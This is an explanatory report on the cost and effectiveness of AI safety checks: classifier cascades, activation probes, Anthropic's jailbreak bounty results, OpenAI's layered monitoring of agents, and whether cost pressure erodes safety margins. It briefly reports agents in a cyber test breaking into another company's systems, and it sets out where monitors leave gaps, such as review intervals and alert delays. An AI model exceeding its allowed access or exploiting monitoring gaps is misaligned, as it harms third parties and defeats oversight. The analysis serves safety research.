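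Training may make early stops less damaging. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) describes an earlier method, AnytimeReasoner, that cuts a model's reasoning at a random point during training and rewards the model if a second component, which is also trained, can produce a correct answer from the fragment. The model learns to do well on average over many possible deadlines, as in Russell and Subramanian's example of three procedures with an unpredictable deadline. The reward is for correct answers, so a developer who wanted safe early stops would also have to reward safe answers at each cut-off.

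## How do deployed systems divide a safety budget among cheap and expensive checks?

Checking every answer with a large model can take more computation than writing the answers. A cascade avoids most of this computation by first running a check that needs little of it, then using the large model only for suspicious cases. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures for cascades that protect their models.

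### The arithmetic of a cascade

Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the cheap and expensive checks, each as a percentage of the compute used to write the answer. The cheap check escalates a share e of all traffic to the expensive one. It escalates a share r₁ of the harmful exchanges, and the expensive check catches a share r₂ of those. Then

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + e\,c_2, \qquad \text{share of harms caught} = r_1 r_2$$

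Suppose the first check adds 0.1% to computation and escalates 5.5% of traffic, including 95% of harmful exchanges. The second check adds 15% for the traffic it examines and catches 98% of the harmful exchanges it receives. Together, the checks add 0.1% + 0.055 × 15%, or about 0.9%, to computation and catch 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%, of harmful exchanges.

Running the expensive check on every exchange would have a compute overhead of 15% and catch 98% of harmful exchanges, if it did equally well on the ones the cheap check misses. The cascade uses 94% less compute than that but misses 6.9% of harmful exchanges instead of 2%. The difference matters most against people who keep trying. In ten independent attempts, someone would get past the cascade at least once 51% of the time, compared with 18% for the expensive check alone. The cascade would also flag about nine of the ten attempts, so an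 operator who follows up on repeated flags could find the account.

The expensive check accounts for almost nine-tenths of the cascade's cost, so halving the escalated share would save far more than making the cheap check free. Most misses come from the cheap check, which fails to escalate 5% of harmful exchanges, so an operator who can afford more checking should consider escalating more traffic. Suppose that escalating 11% of traffic raises r₁ to 98%. The cascade would then catch 96% of harmful exchanges and cost about 1.75% as much as the answers it checks. For a painkiller answer that costs 1.7 cents, the extra checking would add 0.014 cents. If each harmful answer does $1,000 of damage, that expense is worthwhile when at least one request in about 210,000 is harmful.

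In the formula, r₂ must be measured on the harmful cases that reach the second stage, but operators often test each check separately on the same examples. If the first check catches 95% of the examples and the second catches 98%, the cascade catches between 93% and 95%, depending on how much their misses overlap. Even a perfect second check couldn't raise the total above 95%.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

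Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and what isn't. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude generated training examples from the list, and Anthropic used them to train one classifier that checks what users send and another that checks what the model writes.

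Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two versions of a classifier system, both guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. They were offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be practical.

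Anthropic then built a version that used less compute and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased compute by 23.7%, which would add 0.4 cents to the cost of an answer about painkillers. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant.

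In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make this kind of system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got it to answer at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

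The demonstration was easier to beat than a real deployment. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the answer's instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could fix weaknesses as people found them and investigate users who repeatedly set off the checks.

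### Reusing the model's own computation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic redesigned the system. Anthropic first replaced the two separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless when read alone. The change made checking use 50% more compute, since a larger model now had to read the answers.

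They next tried a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. By the cost formula, the first stage's share of the total is

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 0.10} \approx 77\%$$

which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. In this cascade most of the money went on the cheap check, so the next saving had to come from there.

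They found it in a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the only extra computation is the weighted sum. For a Google model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

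The probe was harder to train because it has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless text before one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening.

Cunningham and colleagues weight the error at each token by e^z, where z is the probe's score before conversion to a probability. A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so there is almost no penalty for rating the opening of a harmful answer as harmless. A confident false alarm carries a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because a single flag stops the answer. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't trigger a flag.

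The probe was compared with separate classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, with each set to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. It did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It flagged more harmless scientific requests, though, which is easier to accept in a first stage than in a final verdict. The recorded attacks targeted other systems, so the attackers had not adapted to the probe.

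In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The verdict combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on the recorded attacks were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

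Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated 5.5% of requests, all of which would have been blocked if the probe alone had decided what to refuse. The full system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, about one in every 110 that the probe escalated.

### Forty times cheaper than what?

Anthropic has described the new system's compute use as 40 times lower, as 3.5% and as about 1%. These figures are consistent but use different baselines. The table's second column comes from Cunningham and colleagues. The third converts those figures into a share of the compute used to generate the answer, assuming that the previous generation's checks still added 23.7%.

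| System | Compute, with last generation = 100 | Approximate share of the answer's compute | Serious breaks found | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 23.7% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 6.6% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.8% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

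The "40 times" compares the production system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four (150/3.5 is about 43). The production system uses 3.5% of the compute that the last generation's checks used, or about 29 times less. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the overhead that matters most to an operator, roughly 1% of the compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The 0.8% in the table is close to this, even though Anthropic measured the 23.7% on a different model.

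The 1% overhead would not hold for every model. A second-stage check uses about the same compute whichever model wrote the answer, so the overhead would be about 3% for a smaller model that used a third as much compute per answer as Opus 4.0. Anthropic reports the 1% for Opus 4.0 but ran the trial on Sonnet 4.5, for which it gives no equivalent figure.

The cascade design accounts for only part of the savings. Moving from the exchange classifier to the two-stage cascade cut computation by a factor of 5.4, but a factor of three came from the newer, more efficient second-stage classifier alone.

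The size of the drop in refusals also depends on which system is the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original 2025 tests to 0.05%. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the last-generation system, which refused 0.073% of requests, the drop is about 32%. The two-stage cascade without the probe refused fewer requests than the production system.

### One serious break in 198,000 attempts

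Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak.

This is the lowest rate of the four systems, but it is based on a single vulnerability. If the production system were no better than the last generation, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which all judge the answer in the context of the request. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on them, less than half the last generation's rate.

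The comparison is loose because the guarded models, the questions and the payment terms changed between rounds. Expert attackers working outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The production system might do better against the same effort, but 1,736 hours of testing that found no universal jailbreak isn't enough to show whether it would.

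Google DeepMind published a similar design at about the same time, according to *AI safety at the frontier* (2026). Its probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They monitor only the user's input and read one middle layer of the model instead of every layer. Existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method DeepMind tested. Reading a single layer may be part of the reason, since Anthropic's probe got worse when it used fewer layers. Cybersecurity is also a harder subject because defenders and attackers often ask the same questions.

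### Which cases deserve the expensive check?

A cascade usually escalates the cases that its cheap check finds suspicious or uncertain. This wastes money if the expensive check would get them wrong too. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, instead predict how much the expensive check would improve the verdict. For a case x whose correct label is y, they define the delegation value as

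$$v(x,y) = P_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x)$$

where each P is the probability that a checker gives to the correct label. This is the gain part of the value of computation, and escalating the cases with the highest v applies the equal-value rule to checks.

The task in the experiments was to identify high-stakes conversations. One case was a routine report on a wrist scan. The probe correctly gave it only a 5% chance of being high-stakes, but the large model rated it as almost certainly high-stakes, so v was −0.95. An older rule, which escalates the cases nearest the middle of the probe's ranking, would have sent it to the large model and replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In another case, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe was confidently wrong and the large model was right, so v was about +1, but the older rule would not have escalated it.

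A deployed system can't calculate v because it doesn't have the correct label. Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict v from the same activations, and the system escalates a case when the predicted v exceeds a threshold λ.

The method chooses the escalation threshold, λ, with a statistical test on labelled examples. Suppose the operator wants to escalate at most 30% of traffic and accepts a 10% chance that the chosen threshold will break this limit. With 555 test examples, about as many as in the experiments, a threshold passes if it escalates no more than about 152 of them, or 27.4%. The margin below 30% allows for luck in the sample. The method starts with the threshold least likely to break the limit and stops at the first failure, which keeps the chance of approving any bad threshold below 10%. It then picks the approved threshold that gave the best results on a separate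 set of examples.

An operator can also reverse the goals, guaranteeing a minimum accuracy and escalating as few cases as possible. Pona and colleagues tried this on 500 random splits of their data, aiming for at least 80% accuracy with the same 10% chance of failure. The table compares their method with accepting any threshold that reached 80% accuracy on the examples.

| | With the statistical test | Without it |
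|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the method found a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Trials in which the threshold missed the target on new data | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |
| Average share escalated | 45.2% | 20.8% |

Without the test, the operator would miss the target almost half the time. The test prevents most of these failures by leaving a margin of about two points, but it more than doubles the share of answers escalated. If the expensive check uses 15% as much compute as the answer, escalation adds 6.8% on average with the test and 3.1% without it. In a third of trials, the method found no acceptable threshold, and the operator would have to collect more examples, improve a checker or lower the target.

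Predicting the benefit also gave more accurate verdicts for the same budget. When up to 35% of cases could be escalated to a strong 27-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 2.8 points higher than under the older rule. The advantage was 6.6 points when the second checker was a 1-billion-parameter model that was usually worse than the probe. The new method also escalated only about 35% of cases when the limit was 80%, whereas the older rule always used its full quota.

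The two rules differed in which conversations they escalated to the strong model. With a 20% budget, the older rule escalated 35% of the conversations about using software tools, where the strong model helped least, and 11% of those about online harm, where it helped most. The new rule escalated 7.5% and 32% of these groups, respectively.

The guarantees assume that future cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the labelled examples. Attackers who adapt can break this assumption, as they can with performance profiles built from past traffic. The budget guarantee also holds only on average, so the system may escalate far more than 30% of cases in some hours.

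Accuracy is also a poor target when harms are rare. About half of the examples in these experiments were high-stakes, but if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a system that lets everything through is 99.9% accurate. An operator would do better to set a limit on the share of harmful requests missed. To show with 90% confidence that a cascade misses at most 5% of them, the operator needs to test it on 45 harmful examples and find no misses. A 1% limit requires 230 examples with no misses. Collecting that many is feasible, but making them representative of future attacks is much harder.

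### Checks that have to be quick

The average delay from a cascade can hide long waits for some requests. If the slower check takes two seconds and runs on 5.5% of requests, it adds only 0.11 seconds to the average wait, but those requests are each delayed by the full two seconds. An operator who promised that 99% of replies would start within a second would break that promise. To keep it, the operator would have to escalate fewer than 1% of requests, shorten the check, or start sending the answer before the check finishes.

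A reasoning checker can save time by writing less. At 100 tokens a second, a verdict with 200 tokens of reasoning takes two seconds, and one with 50 takes half a second. The cost falls by a smaller proportion. When GPT-6 Luna reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200, reading accounts for two-thirds of the cost, so cutting the reasoning by three-quarters saves only a quarter of the total. If the shorter reasoning lowers r₂ from 98% to 96%, the cascade in the first example catches 91% of harms instead of 93%.

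A checker under a strict token limit may return no verdict, which is dangerous if the system proceeds when a check fails. Developers therefore need to train the checker to reason briefly or test that it can.

OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard, its open reasoning checker, can take too much time and compute to run on all of a platform's content. It has also found that classifiers, which write no reasoning, can still give better verdicts when trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples. The classifiers' main drawback is that they must be retrained when the policy changes, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard can apply a new policy as soon as someone writes it. A developer could use the reasoning checker while the policy is changing and train a quick classifier once it settles.

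A slow checker can also help train a fast one. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the graded verdicts of a much larger classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4, which moved computation from deployment to training. In this case, ordinary yes-or-no labels worked about as well as the larger model's verdicts.

OpenAI sometimes shows the user an answer before its internal checker, Safety Reasoner, has finished checking it, and can still step in if the checker finds something unsafe. If the check took two seconds and started when the answer did, the user of the painkiller chatbot would see 200 of the answer's 300 tokens before the check finished, which is too late if the first sentence contains a dangerous number. Anthropic's exchange classifier reduces this exposure by checking the answer in small batches as the model writes it. Safety Reasoner similarly checks images and Sora 2 videos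 in steps during generation.

### What OpenAI spends

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total compute in "some of our recent launches". It often starts a launch with strict policies and relatively heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the product. In the announcement, OpenAI does not name the launches, say how long the share stayed that high, give a typical figure or define total compute.

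The design of the first stage may help explain how much compute the checks use. Anthropic's probe screens for signs of harm, while OpenAI's first-stage classifiers for biology and self-harm screen for the subject. Recognising a subject is easier, so these classifiers probably miss less, but they also escalate harmless questions about it. The compute used for checking therefore grows with the share of traffic about the subject. If 10% of a product's traffic were about such subjects and each reasoning check used twice as much compute as the answer, checking would use 17% of the total compute.

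OpenAI's second figure is for monitoring its own models. It widened this monitoring after agents running one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the wider monitoring uses "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it added all other tool-using inference by Astra.

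The 20% is measured relative to the monitored compute. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, monitoring would add 10% to the whole, but the August post doesn't say how much it monitors. It does say the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research, so it should not be read as the overhead of monitoring customers. The figure also excludes any monitorability tax, the extra compute for running a model whose reasoning is easier to read.

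The system is a longer cascade. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, which are activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. With costs c₀ to c₃ and escalation rates e₁ to e₃, the cost formula becomes

$$\text{cost} = c_0 + e_1\big(c_1 + e_2(c_2 + e_3 c_3)\big)$$

The probes run on every token and should use very little compute, so nearly all of the 20% must come from the later layers. Anthropic's cascade adds about 1%, but it checks single exchanges for one kind of misuse. OpenAI's investigators check an agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of its activity for several kinds of misbehaviour, including data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards.

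Long records can make such checks expensive. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each. A reviewer that rereads the whole record after every step reads 5.05 million tokens. If the agent is Astra, its 100,000 output tokens cost $5 at list prices. The reading costs another 50 cents if Luna is the reviewer, or $50.50 if Astra is. Reviewing every tenth step cuts Luna's reading cost to 5.5 cents, but the agent can then take up to ten steps between reviews. Storing intermediate results between reviews would lower these reading costs.

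OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out the problem within another 30 minutes. If both steps took the full time, an agent could keep working for an hour after the first flag.

In September 2026, OpenAI extended misalignment monitoring to all tool-using inference in Astra's external deployment, "with significant compute cost". The announcement doesn't include a percentage. The system is similar to the internal one, but the internal system's 20% figure may not apply because customers' tasks may be shorter or less suspicious than research workloads.

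The external monitor can stop a task automatically. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review the action before the task continues, while a task run through the programming interface stops. OpenAI expects some false alarms, including during long agent tasks. Even if a monitor wrongly stopped only 0.05% of steps, independently of one another, it would interrupt 9.5% of harmless 200-step tasks.

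OpenAI hopes to align future models well enough that they never trigger these safeguards, but better behaviour might not save much compute. In Anthropic's trial, more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe escalated did not end in a refusal, so the second stage worked almost entirely on exchanges that the system then allowed. Even if every user and model behaved perfectly, reducing that work would take a more accurate probe.

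## Does cost pressure predictably erode safety margins?

A company that runs a cascade can make it cheaper in an afternoon by escalating less traffic or shortening the checker's reasoning. The savings show up on the next bill, but any resulting harm may take months to appear, and much of it may fall on other people. An economist would therefore expect the company to underspend on safety, and a small change to the stopping rule gives an estimate of the shortfall.

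### The prediction

In the original rule, the operator bears the whole harm H. Suppose instead that it bears a fraction φ, through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or its own conscience, and that users and strangers bear the rest. The company then minimises

$$C(t) = \varphi\,pH e^{-kt} + ct$$

and the same derivation as before gives

$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{k\varphi pH}{c}, \qquad \text{remaining risk} = \frac{c}{k\varphi H}$$

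If k and H stay the same, the remaining risk doubles when the price of compute doubles, and rises tenfold when the company's share of the harm falls to a tenth. The table uses the numbers from the earlier stopping-rule example, at the original price of compute.

| Company's share of the harm | Tokens | Harmful answers per million | Compute cost | Expected harm to the company | Expected harm to others |
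|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6,900 | 10 | 6.9 cents | 1 cent | none |
| Half | 6,200 | 20 | 6.2 cents | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| A tenth | 4,600 | 100 | 4.6 cents | 1 cent | 9 cents |
| A hundredth | 2,300 | 1,000 | 2.3 cents | 1 cent | 99 cents |
| A thousandth | 0 | 10,000 | none | 1 cent | $9.99 |

With φ = 0.1, the company saves 2.3 cents per request and other people lose nine cents. The painkiller chatbot's limit was ten harmful answers per million, and this company would give ten times that many.

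The company's own expected harm is one cent in every row, because φH multiplied by c/(kφH) is always c/k. A manager who looked only at the company's losses could not tell the safest row from the most dangerous one.

Slow answers also lose the company business. A model that reasons at 100 tokens a second takes ten seconds to write a thousand tokens, and some users will leave before it finishes. If each ten-second delay costs the company four cents in lost business, the effective price of a thousand tokens rises from one cent to five. With φ = 0.1, the best budget then falls from 4,600 tokens to 3,000, and harmful answers rise from 100 per million to 500. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of delay only if they are also faster.

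The effect can be larger when safety improves slowly with extra compute. In the search experiments by Qiu and colleagues, each doubling of the search width lowered attack success by about eight percentage points. At that rate, a company that bears a tenth of the harm would choose a tenth of the width it would choose if it bore all the harm, and attack success would be about 27 points higher.

### Drift towards the limit

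In the formula, a company works out its best budget and moves straight to it. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a slower process in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), a paper about industrial accidents. He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving inside three boundaries. Beyond one boundary the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond another the staff have more work than they can manage, and beyond the third there are accidents. Managers push for savings and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both move the organisation towards the accident boundary, and people may discover where it is only by crossing it.

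Rasmussen thought layered safeguards were especially prone to this, because weakening one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and a separate filter catches 93% of the rest. If the two fail independently, seven harmful requests in 10,000 succeed. If the operator switches to a cheaper filter that catches only 80%, the number rises to 20. That is almost three times as many, but the system still stops 99.8% of harmful requests, and a casual test would probably miss the change.

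The formula predicts that the company will become safer when compute gets cheaper, but in Rasmussen's account it keeps moving towards the limit for as long as somebody is pressing for savings.

Drift is easier to find after an accident than before one. Rasmussen discussed the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Investigators could trace the disaster to a series of ordinary decisions, but critics of drift models object that the same search would find similar decisions at companies whose ferries never capsized. Researchers at Berkeley who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control also found organisations that stayed very safe under heavy pressure. Jean-Christophe Le Coze, who has written about Rasmussen's legacy, favours a more constructivist version of the model, in which people inside the organisation partly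 define the safety limit. This applies to AI companies that write their own criteria for acceptable risk, since they can change the criteria as well as the system.

Rasmussen did not think accidents were inevitable. He wanted organisations to show people how close they were to the safety boundary. A fair test of his account would count moves away from the boundary as well as towards it, and include companies that have had no accidents.

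### Telling erosion from efficiency

A cut to the safety budget is erosion if safety falls, and efficiency if safety stays the same or improves. Telling them apart requires measuring safety before and after the cut.

Spending alone can be misleading. If a better checker doubles k for the company that bears a tenth of the harm, its best budget falls by 42%, from 4,600 tokens to about 2,650, and harmful answers fall from 100 per million to 50. If attackers instead learn to evade the checker and k halves, the best budget rises to 7,800 tokens, but harmful answers double to 200 per million. Someone who saw only the budgets would conclude that the company had become careless in the first case and careful in the second.

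### OpenAI's router

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a quick model and a slower reasoning model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. In September, OpenAI began using the router to send sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models.

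In December OpenAI ended automatic switching between models for free users and subscribers to Go, its $5 plan. They got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they chose a reasoning model themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching. The Decoder, citing a report in WIRED, gives two likely reasons. Reasoning models cost more to run, and a source said that their slow replies had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience, and that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety tests. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to saving money.

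The dates make it less clear that the company removed a safety feature to save money. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the router had stopped sending distressed users to reasoning models two months earlier. On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, announced that it now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking, and began routing these conversations to Instant unless the user had chosen a reasoning model.

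OpenAI achieved this improvement through training. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. In results that OpenAI published with GPT-5.1, Instant gave unsafe responses in 5.6% of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 53.4% for Thinking, the reasoning model. But Instant had not improved since August on conversations in which users expressed an intention to harm themselves. It failed 10.7% of those tests, compared with 4.1% for Thinking.

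The results for the December models are similarly uneven. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses reported in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 11.7% | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Self-harm | 7.5% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 5.5% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Illicit activity | 14.7% | 17.3% | 4.7% |
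| Harassment | 16.4% | 23.0% | 14.1% |
| Hate | 10.3% | 19.8% | 7.7% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 12.2% | 2.5% |

OpenAI was right about mental health, but across its 11 categories of disallowed content, Instant did better than Thinking in only two, matched it in one and did worse in eight. Instant also did much worse against jailbreaks, although OpenAI attributes some of those errors to its grading software. The tests consist of hard cases, so the failure rates are far higher than ordinary users would see. OpenAI gives no sample sizes, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret.

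The change made the system more efficient at handling mental health conversations. One-time training replaced extra computation on every conversation, and the model that used less computation gave better answers. But the change eroded the safety margin for requests about illicit activity that the router would have sent to Thinking. The average effect was probably small because the router sent so little free traffic to Thinking. If 7% of hard illicit requests moved from Thinking to Instant, the rate of unsafe responses across all such requests would rise from 16.4% to 17.3%.

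A month later, on 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the reasoning itself by lowering the two shorter thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking, because users preferred faster responses. The update also lowered the Extended setting by mistake, and OpenAI took 25 days to restore it. On 3 February, it made another small cut to the standard setting. The deliberate cuts fit the pattern Rasmussen would expect, a series of small steps that each have a sensible reason. OpenAI's notes discuss quality and speed but give no safety results for the old and new settings. Fu and colleagues found that an OpenAI open model became much less safe at lower effort when it had to infer a harmful aim, so the effect of these cuts on safety was worth testing.

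### A month of lower effort in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also has a default effort setting, which Anthropic lowered from high to medium on 4 March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, calling the change "the wrong tradeoff".

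In its account, Anthropic doesn't mention a shortage of computing capacity and says it never intentionally degrades its models. But it also says that medium effort helped users get more out of their usage limits. Those limits ration compute, so the decision was partly about cost even if capacity was not short.

Two other changes made the complaints worse. On 26 March, Anthropic started deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, to save computation and make them quicker to resume. A bug made the software delete reasoning at every later turn, so the model lost the record of why it had made earlier choices. The bug also forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored, and Anthropic believes this used up customers' usage limits faster. On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write less, but withdrew the instruction four days later when a wider set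 of tests showed a 3% drop in one evaluation.

The complaints were about code quality, and Anthropic reported no change in safety, so the episode is weak evidence about safety margins. It is good evidence about how companies find out they have cut too much. Programmers use the product for hours a day and notice when it gets worse. Even so, Anthropic took 34 days to reverse the lower default, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems.

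A rise in rare harms would be far harder to notice. Suppose a lower setting doubled harmful answers from 10 to 20 per million. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, the company would need about 2.4 million correctly labelled requests at each setting. Users would be little help, because hardly any would see a harmful answer, and those who did might have requested it.

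Most users also kept the medium default, even after Anthropic added notices explaining how to change it. A company that lowers a default therefore lowers the setting for most of its customers, even if they can change it back.

### Do cheaper models resist attacks less well?

If cost pressure erodes safety, cheaper models might be easier to attack. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three tiers, called Sol, Terra and Luna, and comparing them would show how well the model customers get at each price resists attack. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the tiers as three different models, so they differ in much more than the compute spent on each answer, and a gap in resistance could come from size or training.

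The table combines prices from OpenAI, including a promotional price for Sol, with failure rates from the system card. The figures for the automated attacker, GPT-Red, come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-Red to find instructions that make other models misbehave.

| | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $20 | $12 | $1.20 |
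| Planted instructions, automated attacker | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Planted instructions, known attacks on search and tools | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Self-harm, single hard prompts | 5.5% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 14.4% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| Failing to protect a user's data during a coding task | 17% | 19% | 27% |

Only the last row gets steadily worse as the price falls. Against the automated attacker, the cheapest model did best, possibly because a weaker model is worse at carrying out both its owner's instructions and an attacker's. Zaremba and colleagues saw something similar when models with very little reasoning could not do the arithmetic an attacker wanted.

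Another benchmark gives the opposite result. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results in which attackers succeeded against Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, and the other GPT-5.6 models were less robust. Price is a poor guide to robustness when developers differ as much as they do here. Sol's rate was ten times that of Claude Opus 5, whereas the difference between OpenAI's most expensive and cheapest tiers was less than a third in tests with OpenAI's own attacker.

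Added safeguards can also matter more than the model tier. Anthropic tested its models as browser agents against an automated attacker. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time against Haiku 4.5, the small model, and 8.0% against the larger Opus 4.5. With improved safeguards, the rates fell to 2.4% and 1.4%. Attacks therefore succeeded much less often against Haiku with safeguards than against Opus without them.

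OpenAI runs a two-stage monitor for biology and cybersecurity on all three tiers of GPT-5.6, but only Sol and Terra have new classifiers that read the model's internal activations and can pause an answer while it is being written. OpenAI says it matches safeguards to each model's capabilities. By the equal-value rule, a less capable model should get less protection if it can do less harm. However, OpenAI treats all three models as having high capability in both subjects. Saving compute seems an unlikely motive for leaving the classifiers off the third tier, because such classifiers use very little of it, though training one for each model takes work.

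Luna, the cheapest tier, became the default for free ChatGPT users in August 2026, and they cannot use Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August supplement to the system card, compares updated versions of the two models at their lowest effort settings, which handle most of the traffic. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of Sol's responses broke the rules, compared with 8.9% of Luna's. Paying users therefore got no more protection on this test than free users.

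Both did worse than the model they replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which broke the rules in 3.3% of responses. OpenAI found the decline statistically significant for Sol, but saw no increase in bad responses during trials with real users. GPT-5.3 Instant, from March, had failed 18.4% of the time, so free users were better off on this test in August than in March, though worse off than in June. Steady drift would have produced a more consistent decline.

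### Where safety spending rose

Some safety spending has grown under the same commercial pressure. OpenAI accepted an overhead of roughly 20% to monitor its own models. For GPT-5.6, it also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it says it tested the safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release. Anthropic greatly reduced the computation its classifiers need, with no measured loss of protection.

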